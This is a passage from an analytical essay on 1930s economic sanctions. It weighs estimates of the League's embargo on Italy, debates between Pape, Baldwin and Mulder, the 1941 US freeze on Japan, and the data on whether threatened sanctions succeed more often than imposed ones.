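He compared the coal Italy needed between November and June, about 11 million tonnes, with what it could still have obtained. The state railways held 2.9 million tonnes in stock, Italian mines would have produced 1 million, and Germany actually delivered 4.7 million, which would have left Italy 22 percent short.

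If the government had shared out the shortage evenly, the economy would have collapsed. But industry needed only 6.4 million tonnes, and a dictatorship could make other users go without. If households and other non-industrial users had burned a third less, the gap would have shrunk to 0.9 million tonnes. Modest cuts in textiles, construction and building materials would have saved another 0.3 million. Ristuccia also left out private stocks, although the trade minister, Felice Guarneri, recalled that firms held about six months' supply of fuel and metals. Ristuccia concluded that Italians would have had colder homes but the factories would have kept running, provided Germany went on selling.

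For oil, Ristuccia used monthly data from 1930 to 1935 to fit an equation relating the crude oil that Italian industry used per unit of output to wages, import prices, the stock of capital and the season. He then projected demand into the spring of 1936 and compared it with what the United States might have supplied. The United States had committed to keeping exports at normal peacetime levels, and the result depends almost entirely on what level counts as normal.

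| US crude supplied per month | Italian response | Effect on industrial output |
|---|---|---|
| 11,415 tonnes, the highest pre-war month | none | down 28 percent, March to June |
| 11,415 tonnes | oil price doubled relative to wages | almost none |
| about 2,000 tonnes, the pre-war average | none | down 80 percent in March |

So the 80 percent collapse that Malešič cites assumes that the Americans would have held themselves to the strictest reading of "peacetime".

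These figures are less reliable than they appear. The equation implies that Italian industry would have needed 8,400 tonnes of crude in April, 31,656 in May and none in June, an implausible swing for a real economy. Crude was also a small part of Italy's oil supply. Italy recorded only about 236,000 tonnes of it in 1935, while transport and industry burned about 3.6 million tonnes of fuel oil and similar products in 1937.

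The published version of the study, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), adds fuel oil and oil residues. Italy now appears vulnerable to an oil embargo by the League alone, as long as the United States kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels. A coal embargo still makes no difference. Trade figures in the earlier version help to explain the change on oil. In the year to June 1935, the United States never supplied more than 9 percent of Italy's residual oil imports or 19 percent of its fuel oil imports in any month. Holding American sales at that level would have left Italy with very little of either.

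The League's own oil experts had said much the same in February 1936. They thought an embargo would work if the Americans limited their exports to the normal level before 1935. Otherwise, it would only make oil more expensive and harder to buy. Even a universal embargo would take three to three and a half months to have its full effect.

None of this would necessarily have stopped the army. The experts put Italy's oil stocks at 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes and the war's consumption at 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month, so the troops could have fought for almost two years on stocks alone if the army had priority. Hitler's interpreter recalled Mussolini saying in 1938 that mineral sanctions would have forced him out of Ethiopia "within a week", which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. An industrial collapse at home might still have made him accept a settlement, but a model of oil demand cannot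 show whether it would have.

Deterrence depended on what Mussolini expected before he invaded, and he had little reason to expect the United States to join an oil embargo. Ristuccia thought Britain and France could have persuaded Washington to join if they had wanted to, but he called this a personal opinion.

The first American and European sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 exempted oil, gas and farm exports. According to the New Statesman, energy sanctions met resistance because of fears that consumers would revolt against high prices.

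### Why targets hold out

*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) argues that even severe sanctions rarely hurt enough to change a government's policy. Pape describes three ways economic pressure can change policy. The government may decide that its aim isn't worth the economic damage, the public may pressure it to back down, or a revolt may replace it with a government willing to do so. Pape thinks modern states are well protected against all three.

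He argues that nationalism makes people willing to endure a great deal rather than abandon what they see as the nation's interests, even in weak or badly organised states. Foreign pressure often strengthens the government's standing, because conceding would now mean giving in to foreigners. States with a competent administration can also limit the damage by finding substitutes. Even an unpopular and inefficient government can protect itself and its supporters by shifting the losses onto its opponents.

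Italy fits this account well. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* notes that Mussolini used the sanctions to rally support for the war and blamed the countries imposing them for economic hardship. His government stopped building work to save materials for more important industries. In Ristuccia's coal calculation, Italy survives because households go cold, which is much the kind of burden-shifting Pape has in mind.

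Pape's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He asks whether sanctions can achieve ambitious political goals on their own, and few of the Hufbauer cases he re-examined ended after a threat alone. He sets aside trade disputes and does not deny that economic pressure can make military force more effective. He treats attempts to weaken an opponent's military production as a separate strategy, so his argument has little bearing on denial.

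The nationalism argument also needs an independent way to tell how much a target values its aim. Otherwise, its defenders can explain away any concession by saying the government never cared enough about the issue. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports that Pape himself accepts that South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French nuclear reprocessing plant under American and Canadian pressure. South Korea was strongly nationalist, but it depended heavily on the United States.

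Embargoes can also be slow to work. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably get Iraq out of Kuwait, but that history suggested this would take one to two years. The American-led coalition went to war the following month, before their prediction could be tested.

### Baldwin's reply

How often sanctions succeed is a different question from whether two years of them would have been better than that war. David Baldwin thinks sceptics routinely confuse the two. In *Economic Statecraft*, he asked whether scholars apply an "analytical 'double standard'" to economic measures by dwelling on their failures and playing down their achievements (quoted in Jentleson, *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, 2000).

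Baldwin develops the point, and criticises Pape by name, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*. Governments choose among the options they have, so they can learn little from a low success rate without knowing the success rates and costs of the alternatives. Suppose that reversing an invasion is worth 100 to the imposers. An embargo costs them 10 and works one time in four, for an expected net gain of 15. A war costs 90 and works nine times in ten, for an expected net gain of zero. The embargo is the better choice even though it usually fails. Baldwin complains that very few studies of sanctions make this comparison, and that many ignore costs.

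Jentleson accepts that governments have to weigh sanctions against the alternatives, but warns against choosing them merely because the alternatives look worse. Sanctions can strengthen the target's will to resist, harm civilians and strain alliances. He also doubts that a government always gains credibility by accepting losses to impose them. Other governments judge its good sense as well as its resolve, and failing after heavy losses can make it look weak.

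Baldwin's argument supports imposing sanctions better than it supports threatening them. A government planning an invasion cares about whether an embargo will happen and how much it will hurt, not whether it is the imposers' best option. If sanctions harm the imposers less than war would, they are more likely to happen, but that doesn't make them hurt the target more.

Baldwin also counts sanctions as a partial success whenever they harm a target for refusing to comply. Pape objects that sanctions can never fail under this definition. The definition is too generous as a test of whether a target changed course, but it has more merit for deterrence, because the next government thinking of invading a neighbour will look at how much the last invader suffered. In 1936 such a government would have seen that Italy kept Ethiopia and that the League lifted its sanctions about ten weeks after Addis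 Ababa fell.

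## The case that a feared embargo leads to self-sufficiency or war

President Herbert Hoover feared that a boycott of Japan would mean war. According to EBSCO's *Stimson Doctrine*, he expected such a war to bring more hardship to Americans already suffering in the Depression. The sceptics expect a target to disbelieve the threat or sit out the embargo, but Hoover worried that Japan would take the embargo seriously and respond with its army.

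Hoover's secretary of state, Henry Stimson, favoured a firmer line, but in November 1931 he had to tell the American ambassador in London that the United States would not enforce a trade embargo, although it wouldn't obstruct anyone else's. Hoover's military advisers thought that defeating Japan would take five or six years. The administration settled for a note in January 1932 refusing to recognise gains that Japan made by breaking its treaties. Japan attacked Shanghai soon afterwards, and Hoover again turned down proposals for a boycott, as *American Foreign Policy in Growth and Action* recounts. In August 1932 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, reported that Japan's military would welcome war.

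Grew's report supports Hoover's fear, but holding back did not restrain Japan either. In January 1933 its forces also took the province of Jehol.

### From fear of blockade to conquest

Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* extends this worry to the whole of the 1930s. Mulder thinks League sanctions were strong enough to frighten Germany, Italy and Japan, contrary to the usual view that they were too weak to frighten anyone. He thinks this fear made the three states more aggressive.

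Mulder's account starts with the memory of the wartime blockade, which Article 16 kept alive by threatening another. The Depression did not make these countries less vulnerable because, as The Nation notes, the value of world trade collapsed but its volume stayed largely constant. In ChinaTalk's interview *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, Mulder explains that oil, coal, iron ore and scrap metal became so cheap that industrial countries without their own supplies relied heavily on imports.

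A government in this position first builds up stocks and looks for substitutes. Substitutes are expensive and rarely cover everything, so it then looks for territory that has what it lacks. It also feels that it has to hurry, because it expects a war to be harder to win later. Mulder calls this feeling "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase he borrows from the historian Christopher Clark.

Italy partly fits this sequence. It was stockpiling coal almost two years before the League imposed sanctions, and in 1935 Mussolini adopted self-sufficiency as a direct answer to them. But the war came out of order, because Italy invaded Ethiopia before the sanctions began. Some of the early pressure also came from private firms. In his reply to reviewers, Mulder points out that these firms had lost confidence in Italy's credit by the spring and summer of 1935, which amounted to a financial boycott months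 before the League acted.

The German case is stronger because officials discussed the connection themselves. In early December 1935, about two weeks after the sanctions on Italy took effect, the Reich Defence Council met to plan for war. Those present included the head of the central bank, Hjalmar Schacht, and the generals Alfred Jodl and Wilhelm Keitel. According to Mulder's interview, they and later Hitler kept returning to Italy's experience and to the need for an economy that could survive without imported raw materials. The Four-Year Plan, which followed in 1936 under Hermann Göring, was supposed to make Germany independent of foreign fuel within eighteen months and ready for a war of conquest within four years.

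Much of the fuel was to come from coal, which the chemical company IG Farben had developed a way to turn into petrol and aviation fuel under heat and very high pressure. The process used enormous amounts of coal and energy, but it suited a country with coal and no oil. IG Farben also sent people to Japan, where the army and navy each ran a competing project using coal from Manchuria and Korea.

Germany secured more raw materials through trade agreements with weaker states in south-eastern Europe, but remained very vulnerable. Hitler reportedly told a Swiss diplomat that he needed Ukraine "so that they cannot again starve us out". The Italian economist Luigi Einaudi noticed the paradox that a state trying to live off its own resources may have to adopt policies so radical that it loses most of its freedom of choice.

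Mulder's thesis and the sceptics' can both be true, because a threat can be too weak to deter and still strong enough to make preparation worthwhile. In the first section's example, the target gains 100 from the act and would lose 135 from an embargo. If it puts the chance of an embargo at one half, its expected loss is 67.5, so it goes ahead. Stockpiles and substitutes that halve the damage would reduce that expected loss by about 34, so they are worth having if they cost less than that. Once they are in place, even a certain embargo would cause a loss of only 67.5, and the imposers could not deter the act however resolute they were.

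### The restrictions on Japan

The United States tightened its restrictions on Japan over three years. Roosevelt began with requests to private companies because the Neutrality Acts required him to treat both sides in a war alike, and an official arms embargo would have hit China too.

| Date | Measure | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1938 | Roosevelt asks firms to stop some sales voluntarily, a "moral embargo" | Japan has been at war in China since 1937 |
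| 1940 | The commercial treaty with Japan expires | Britain is reserving its empire's output for its own war effort |
| Summer 1940 | Washington openly restricts iron ore and scrap metal | France has fallen and Japan is pushing into French Indochina |
| Spring 1941 | Lend-Lease, an American aid programme, begins to supply China and Britain | American industry needs more of its own raw materials |
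| July 1941 | Roosevelt freezes Japanese assets | Japan is occupying southern Indochina |
| August 1941 | Officials withhold the money for oil | Roosevelt is away meeting Churchill |

Japan produced almost no oil at home and bought about four-fifths of its supply from the United States. The nearest alternative was the Dutch East Indies. Mulder estimates that a trade agreement there might have given Japan up to 60 percent of the colony's output, enough to meet Japan's basic needs, but Tokyo demanded too much. According to the Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025), the talks failed on 17 June 1941, and a conference attended by Emperor Hirohito discussed what to do next on 2 July. Later that month, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina.

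Roosevelt answered with the freeze. *The Financial Freeze* (2026), from the history blog Friar Musings, explains that a Japanese buyer needed an export licence for the goods and then a decision by the Foreign Funds Control Committee to release dollars to pay for them. Officials could therefore stop the oil by not releasing the money. Britain and the Dutch government in exile in London joined the embargo. Japanese nationalists spoke of an "ABCD" encirclement by America, Britain, China and the Dutch, which Mulder compares with today's chip controls on China.

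At the end of July the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last about two years, or eighteen months if the country went to war. Each month of waiting used up fuel that the fleet would need for fighting.

Some American officials had considered the danger and dismissed it. In January 1939 John Carter Vincent of the State Department, in a memo listed in the Office of the Historian's *Consideration of sanctions against Japanese policies of aggression*, found little reason to think that Japan would respond to economic measures with war. He would have worried more if the Philippines could have replaced the resources Japan lost, if Japan's army had not been busy in China, or if Japan had not had a hostile Russia to its north. Vincent was looking for the resources in the wrong place, since the oil was in the Dutch East Indies, but the Philippines and its American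 bases lay on the route between there and Japan.

Brigadier General Sherman Miles, the US Army's acting intelligence chief, was similarly confident in his memo *Sanctions against Japan* of 25 July 1941. He advised that effective sanctions would neither force Japan into aggression it had not already planned nor lead it to declare war on the United States. He also believed that America could "wreck completely the economic structure of the Japanese Empire". These judgements are hard to reconcile, since he described the earlier restrictions as too mild to drive Japan towards the Dutch East Indies, which implies that harsher ones might. A pencilled note records that he wrote before hearing of the embargo decision, so his advice cannot have caused it. By contrast, the economist Elizabeth Schumpeter had argued that Western sanctions would make Japan take what it needed by force.

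Mulder thinks an earlier success had made Washington overconfident. In the summer of 1940 the United States held up two tankers in Houston to warn Francisco Franco against joining Germany and Italy in the war. Six ships a month could carry all of Spain's oil, so the warning was easy to convey, and Spain stayed out.

The Japanese government tried three times to negotiate an end to the sanctions and moved definitively towards war only in late November. Many of its leaders expected to lose a long war with the United States. Japan's winter campaign aimed mainly to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and it attacked American forces partly to clear the way.

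### Miller and Copeland on the freeze

Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2023 paperback) focuses on money. Miller, a retired corporate finance executive, found that American experts had expected the war in China to bankrupt Japan, unaware that the Japanese government had hidden a large reserve of dollars in New York. After the reserve was discovered, Japan hurried to withdraw the money. Roosevelt then used a forgotten clause of a 1917 law to freeze what remained. He also barred Japan from selling gold to the US Treasury, the only open gold market left, so Japan could no longer turn its gold into dollars.

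In Miller's account, the American government drifted into a far harsher measure than Roosevelt had chosen. Roosevelt intended the freeze as a temporary shock that would bring Japan "to its senses, not its knees", but Dean Acheson, the official he chose to run it, made it nearly total by refusing to release dollars. Miller reviewed thirty-seven American studies of Japan's shortages and asks why no agency ever calculated what the freeze would do to the Japanese economy as a whole.

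The political scientist Dale Copeland gives Roosevelt much more control. His book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) proposes that trade promotes peace when a state expects it to continue, but makes war more likely when the state expects to lose it. McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in a roundtable on the book, illustrate his reasoning with a country whose income rises from 100 to 110 when it opens up to trade and specialises. If its partner then cuts off trade, income falls to 85, below the starting point, because the economy has come to depend on goods it can no longer get. The country therefore stands to lose 25, made up of the gain from trade (10) and the cost of readjustment (15).

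Patrick Shea objects that such a country could slowly return to 100 by undoing its specialisation. Copeland answers that this helps little if its rivals have meanwhile grown to 115, 120 and 130. He thinks Japan's leaders knew they might eventually recover from the loss of oil, but feared that the United States and the Soviet Union would overtake them in military power first.

Shea also asks why Japan waited until after the cut-off if expectations were what mattered. Copeland replies that governments try diplomacy first, as Japan did until November. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost any delay short of war could count as diplomacy. Copeland reports support for his theory in 86.7 percent of the great-power cases he examined, all of them wars, crises or the periods leading up to them. Benjamin Fordham points out that this selection leaves out relationships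 in which trade helped to keep the peace, such as Britain's with the United States after 1896.

Copeland argues that Roosevelt kept the sanctions to stop Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, knowing they would draw Japan south instead. In his view, Japan was going to attack either north or south, and would have used restored oil supplies to go north. That would have split Soviet forces just when they were needed against Hitler. Mulder doubts that the northern option was realistic, because Japan's leaders were most anxious about oil and the Dutch East Indies had it.

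Miller's account explains how the oil shipments stopped in August better than it explains why they never resumed. After returning from his meeting with Churchill, Roosevelt left the restrictions in place for more than three months, which looks like a choice, whether or not he made it for Copeland's reason. Shea notes that after the cut-off Japan became less threatening towards the Soviet Union and returned to negotiations. If Copeland is right, the embargo helped to prevent a Japanese war with the Soviet Union even as it helped to bring on the war with the United States, so it is a poor example of a threat that simply failed.

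### Would they have expanded anyway?

Germany is the hardest case for the claim that fear of sanctions caused the war. It was already carrying out one of the largest peacetime rearmament programmes in history when its planners discussed Italy's troubles, and Mulder concedes that war with the Nazi regime was "probably inevitable at some point". The idea of a self-sufficient German bloc was also older than the League. Liane Hewitt, reviewing Mulder in a Tocqueville 21 forum, criticises him for ignoring a 1955 book by Henry Cord Meyer, which traced the idea to 1916 and the wartime blockade. Mulder accepts the connection but answers that what governments did in the 1930s differed greatly from such visions. Ministries and companies pursued conflicting plans, and the empire the Nazis built went well beyond the Central European bloc that earlier writers had imagined.

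His reply does not settle which fear was at work. Germans remembered the British navy's blockade and had reason to expect another in any future war with Britain. Abolishing Article 16 would not have removed that danger. Paul Rhode raises a related objection in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, complaining that Mulder never sets out what the victors could plausibly have done in 1919 instead of adopting sanctions. Rhode doubts that they would have created a League able to use only military force.

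Italy's invasion of Ethiopia served old Fascist ambitions for an empire. Japan faced no embargo when it took Manchuria in 1931, and Richard Maass, another of Copeland's reviewers, notes that its leaders had for half a century regarded control of the region as essential to their future power. He wonders whether one can distinguish fear of decline from a wish to rise. Fordham adds that assassinations had helped fill the Japanese government with uncompromising men by 1941. Other leaders facing the same oil shortage might have given up China instead of going to war.

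Reviewers sometimes state Mulder's thesis more strongly than he does. The Nation writes that the threat of sanctions all but compelled Germany, Italy and Japan to turn to conquest, whereas Mulder writes that "blockade-phobia" drove the turn to self-sufficiency "in part". The economic historian Mark Harrison offers the most defensible version in his review of Mulder. He argues that the three states already wanted to overturn the existing order and expected sanctions when they tried. Fear of sanctions then helped determine when they fought, which territories they attacked first and how much they relied on quick victories. For Germany, this claim concerns only the course of the war, but for Japan, the freeze on its assets may also have determined whether it was at war with the United States in December 1941.

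### When a threat needs an assurance

A target that can fight can give way, endure the embargo or go to war. Suppose that giving way would do it 200 units of harm, because it would lose its conquests and invite further demands. A war would do it 150 units of harm on average, and enduring the present embargo 120, so it endures. If the imposers tighten the embargo until enduring it would do 180 units of harm, the target goes to war. No embargo, however harsh, makes it give way, because it expects war to do it less harm than giving way.

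An assurance changes this by reducing what the target loses if it gives way. If the imposers limit their demands and convince the target that trade will resume, that loss might be only 130. The target then settles under the same harsh embargo. So the assurance matters most when the embargo is severe and the target has a military alternative. Against a weak state with no such alternative, imposers may get what they want without an assurance.

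Spain had an easy choice in 1940. The United States wanted Franco to stay out of the Axis, his country was exhausted by civil war, and Hitler had no oil to spare for him. The Americans let the tankers sail after a few weeks, so Franco could see that he would get oil if he stayed out.

Eaton and Engers's model works because sanctions stop as soon as the target meets a known threshold, but the freeze on Japan had no such threshold. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, kept returning to four broad principles rather than specific terms, according to Friar Musings' *When Dialogue Became Distraction*, though both sides understood that he wanted Japan out of China. Tokyo couldn't tell how much oil each smaller concession would release, and the officials who controlled the frozen money had little wish to release any. If Copeland is right, a better-drafted offer would not have helped much,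 because Roosevelt needed the sanctions to stay in place whatever Japan promised about China.

In a 1924 memorandum to the League, Keynes favored helping the victim over punishing the aggressor, partly because punishment was hard to distinguish from an act of war. But aid can also provoke the aggressor. By 1941 American supplies were enabling China to keep fighting Japan, and Mulder thinks this helped convince Japan's leaders that the United States was in effect already at war with them.

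## Whether threats succeed where imposed sanctions fail

Defenders of sanctions expect a credible threat to make the embargo unnecessary. Sceptics expect the target to dismiss the threat as a bluff, or to endure the embargo if it comes. If the defenders are right, threats should succeed more often than the sanctions imposed after threats fail. Researchers have compiled hundreds of relevant cases, but the answer depends heavily on how they count. The fear that embargoes provoke self-sufficiency or war is harder to check this way, because researchers record a target that stockpiles or arms in response to a threat as just another failure.

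### How researchers score the cases

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott gave each case two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the imposer got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so both marks had to be at least 3. A "somewhat successful result" with a "modest contribution" from sanctions just qualifies, while complete success with a minor contribution scores 8 and fails. Their 1990 edition reported an overall success rate of 34 percent. Their figures, as reproduced by Pape, range from 52 percent when the aim was to destabilise a government to 20 percent when it was to weaken a country's military. A 2007 edition, with Barbara Oegg as a fourth author, covered more cases and again reported 34 percent.

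Pape's own figure of 5 percent comes from the 1990 list. He reviewed the 40 cases that the book counts as successes and rejected 35. He attributes 18 of those to force, finds no meaningful concession in 8, classifies 6 as commercial disputes and calls 3 indeterminate. He also thinks 30 of the 115 cases should not have been on the list, but removing them raises his rate only to 6 percent. However, he looked for mistakes only among the claimed successes, so his recount could not add any.

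Much of the gap comes from cases with more than one cause. In 1956 the United States put economic pressure on Britain and France to leave Suez, and the Soviet Union threatened both with nuclear attack. Hufbauer and his colleagues credit the sanctions, while Pape credits the Soviet threat. Pape also credits military threats for two successes claimed for the League, an Italian threat for Yugoslavia's retreat in 1921 and a naval threat for Greece's in 1925. His test, whether sanctions could replace force, is much harder to pass than that of Hufbauer's team, which asked whether sanctions contributed to a result.

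Neither count offers much evidence about threats, because only five cases on the list ended before anyone imposed sanctions. Drezner identifies them as the League's two, a Soviet threat to Romania in 1963, and American threats to South Korea in 1975 and El Salvador in 1987. Hufbauer's team scored four of the five as complete successes. Pape accepts only South Korea and El Salvador, but he finds only five successes on the whole list. So even on his strict count, two of the five threats worked, while imposed sanctions worked in three of more than a hundred cases.

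### Drezner's 195 disputes

Five cases are too few to settle the question, so Drezner looked for a field in which threats are publicly recorded. American law usually requires officials to announce a threat before they punish a country over trade barriers, labour rights or environmental rules. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* pools three existing collections of such disputes. It counts a case as a success only if the target changed its laws or practices and kept the change.

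Washington never imposed the sanctions in 135 of the 195 disputes, and the target made significant concessions in two thirds of these. Targets did so in 42 percent of the 60 disputes where Washington did impose them. The gap was widest over labour rights, where none of the seven imposed sanctions succeeded. It was smallest over trade, where the difference was not quite statistically significant even at the 10 percent level. The environmental cases may understate how well threats work. Elizabeth DeSombre, who collected them, found that many targets gave way within days of the sanctions taking effect, once they saw that Washington was not bluffing.

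None of these disputes was about security, and Pape thinks trade quarrels reveal little about political aims because both governments are only trying to get richer. Drezner answers that telling a foreign state to rewrite its laws is a political demand. He also argues that if security disputes are harder, threats and imposed sanctions should both do worse, leaving the gap between them intact. That is a reasonable argument about whether threats work better than imposed sanctions, but deterrence depends on how often threats work. Threats that succeed two times in three over fishing nets might succeed one time in ten over a province and still outperform imposed sanctions.

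Drezner does mention a few security cases. In 1990 the first Bush administration agreed to approve a Soviet trade deal only if Mikhail Gorbachev pledged to keep his army from cracking down on Lithuania, and Drezner calls this a success. But in January 1991 Soviet troops stormed the television tower in Vilnius and killed more than a dozen people, so the threat delayed a crackdown by a few months at best.

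### The failures that drop out

Drezner's figure of two thirds excludes threats that failed and were followed by sanctions, because he counts those cases as imposed sanctions. A government deciding whether to make a threat needs a success rate that includes those failures. If a threat came before every imposed sanction in his data, threats succeeded in 90 of 195 cases, or 46 percent, barely better than the 42 percent for imposed sanctions.

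The same problem appears in a much larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the current version, which records threats as well as sanctions and includes tariffs, aid cuts, export controls and asset freezes, as long as the imposer made a demand. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) analysed 625 threats from TIES. The target gave in, at least partly, to 134. The imposers followed through on 285 of the remaining 491, and 93 of those sanctions succeeded.

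| Cases | Threat successes as a share of all threats | Threat successes as a share of cases that ended without sanctions | Success of imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drezner, trade | 40 of 86 (47%) | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Drezner, labour | 15 of 33 (45%) | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Drezner, environment | 35 of 76 (46%) | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Drezner, all | 90 of 195 (46%) | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
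| Morgan and Kobayashi | 134 of 625 (21%) | 134 of 340 (39%) | 93 of 285 (33%) |

In the TIES data, threats succeed less often than imposed sanctions if failed threats count against them, and more often if they don't. Both results come from the same 625 cases.

The threats' low success rate of 21 percent doesn't refute the selection effect, because imposers also choose which threats to carry out. They dropped 206 of the 491 cases in which threats had failed, probably starting with the hopeless ones. Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz point out in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (2005) that the sanctions that go ahead should then do better than average. If all 206 would have failed, sanctions against every defiant target would have succeeded in 93 of 491 cases, or 19 percent, slightly less often than the threats did.

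A more robust finding is that most concessions come before sanctions take effect. This was true of 78 percent of the successes in Drezner's data and 59 percent of those in the TIES data. A list made up almost entirely of imposed sanctions, like Hufbauer's, therefore misses more than half of the successes of economic pressure.

The results also depend on how thoroughly researchers look for threats. The institute that keeps the Hufbauer list recorded five cases of Russia imposing sanctions on other countries in the 1990s, with a success rate of 40 percent. Drezner, who included threats, found thirty-nine Russian cases over the same period, with a success rate of 59 percent. Both kinds of list miss ultimatums that neither side made public.

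### Why some threats work

One possible explanation is the cost to the target. According to *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues found in the TIES data that threats of severe damage are far more effective than milder ones. Pape, however, found no significant relationship between a target's economic loss and the success of sanctions. Selection could explain both findings, because targets that cannot bear a heavy loss will usually give in to the threat, so those that suffer the loss are mostly stubborn. But Pape had only eight cases of heavy loss, too few to show much either way.

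Targets also need to know what the imposer wants and whether it will carry out its threat. In Morgan and Kobayashi's analysis, threats that spelled out how to avoid sanctions were markedly more successful. Kleinberg argues that targets look at an imposer's record, and her results suggest that states that carry out their threats have more success with later ones. Her main cautionary example is American policy towards China, which the United States had granted normal tariff treatment in 1980, subject to annual renewal. After the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, American politicians repeatedly threatened to withdraw this treatment over human rights, but never did. One business group estimated that withdrawal could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. In 1994 President Clinton stopped tying renewal to human rights, although China had conceded nothing on the issue.

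Public commitment should help too, because a leader who threatens openly may lose support at home for backing down. Hovi and colleagues model this. Suppose the imposer loses 50 if it tolerates a violation and 60 if it imposes sanctions harsh enough to end it. It would then do better to tolerate the violation, so the threat is empty. If voters would punish inaction with a further loss of 20, doing nothing means losing 70, and the threat becomes credible. The model also allows for mild sanctions, which a government may choose because they quiet its critics and do it little harm, even though the target can easily bear them.

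Researchers often use democracy as a stand-in for this kind of public pressure. Morgan and Kobayashi find that democracies are more likely than other states to impose sanctions after a threat fails, but their threats are no more successful. This may be because targets don't notice the difference, or because democracies make threats over harder issues.

### A test of the bargaining model

Morgan and Kobayashi set out mainly to test the standard explanation of the selection effect. They use a model Morgan had developed earlier with Anne Miers, in which the imposer doesn't know whether the target is weak or tough. A tough target never gives in, while a weak one would give in once sanctions began but sometimes resists the threat in the hope of passing for tough. The imposer therefore has to carry out some of its threats, or every weak target would bluff.

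If governments reason like this, threats should work better when the imposer cares more about the issue. Imposers should also be less likely to follow through when sanctions would hurt the target badly, because a target that defies such a threat is probably tough. The data showed the reverse in both cases. The most clearly supported of six such predictions was that threats succeed more often when sanctions would cost the imposer little, but even this result weakened once the analysis allowed for other influences. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that the two sides take very little account of each other, at least in the way the theory requires.

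The result on how much the imposer cares is less damaging than it looks. The measure treats an issue as important to the imposer if it involves military action, territory or arms supplies to others, but it treats all of these issues as important to the target too. The result may therefore show only that targets resist hardest over war and territory.

That counts against deterrence whichever theory is right. The coefficients in their simplest analysis imply that a threat succeeds about 24 percent of the time when security is not at stake and sanctions would cost the imposer little. The rate falls to 11 percent when security is at stake, and to 3 percent when the sanctions would also cost the imposer a lot. The 3 percent figure is shaky because the effect of the imposer's cost is no longer statistically significant when they add controls.

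Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that the usual models misrepresent the costs of sanctions. A firm that loses a foreign supplier finds another one, changes its business or closes. Once it has adjusted, lifting the sanctions may do it little good, and switching back may be expensive. If most of the damage is this one-time cost of adjusting, a government might rather give in to a threat than suffer any sanctions, yet have no reason to give in after the economy has adjusted. Such a government may still defy the threat because it expects lax enforcement, and by the time it learns otherwise, its economy has already borne most of the cost. On this account, threats matter more than imposed sanctions, though for a different reason than in the bargaining models.

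### When sanctions work after a threat has failed

Imposed sanctions still succeeded in a third of the TIES cases, which is puzzling if targets foresee what is coming. Hovi and colleagues reason that a threat may fail because the target thinks it is a bluff, thinks the sanctions will be bearable, or expects sanctions whatever it does. Imposing sanctions can then work only if the target was wrong on one of these points and discovers its mistake afterwards.

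In 1933 Soviet authorities tried six British citizens for espionage and sabotage despite a British threat to restrict imports of Soviet goods. Britain imposed an embargo a week after the trial and promised to lift it once the two men in prison came home. Talks began by June, and Moscow released the men soon afterwards. The quick reversal suggests that the Soviet government had thought the threat was a bluff, though Hovi and colleagues admit this is hard to prove. The embargo is also one of the five cases that Pape accepts as successes.

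Their example of a target that underestimated the damage is Rhodesia, whose white government expected the sanctions of 1965 to collapse. This example is weaker, because the government held out for more than a decade and Pape credits the guerrilla war with ending white rule.

Libya's case shows that an assurance can secure compliance without harsher sanctions. Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, apparently because it believed that the United States would block any lifting of UN sanctions even if it complied. After the Security Council stated explicitly that it would suspend the sanctions once Libya surrendered the men, Libya sent them to the Netherlands for trial.

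### States that never sought the bomb

Nearly all these cases concern governments that had already done something the imposer disliked. Miller's study of nuclear weapons comes closer to testing deterrence, because it includes countries that never started a weapons programme.

Miller bases his argument on amendments that Congress passed in 1976 and 1977, which cut off aid to countries that traded in the technology for making bomb material without accepting safeguards. In his data, states that depended on the United States no longer started nuclear weapons programmes after that. The states that still started them had little to lose, and sanctions on them mostly failed. The threat of sanctions can therefore deter even when the sanctions Washington actually imposes have a poor record.

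Miller studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Both had already begun work on weapons, but they show the kind of pressure he has in mind. In 1975 and 1976 the United States and Canada pressed South Korea to give up a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials put financing for a civilian reactor in doubt and hinted that the whole relationship was at risk, including the alliance that protected South Korea from the North. South Korea cancelled the plant. Pape counts this as a success for sanctions only because he found no firm evidence for another explanation. Hufbauer's team recorded a success in Taiwan because it promised in 1976 to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Pape recorded a failure because it carried on.

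Other things besides sanctions changed in the 1970s. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed on common export rules, which work by denying technology rather than by deterring governments from seeking it. American protection also made a bomb less necessary. It cannot explain everything, since South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes while under it, but both had reason to doubt it at the time. Miller's results make it likely that sanctions deterred some governments, but do not show how many.

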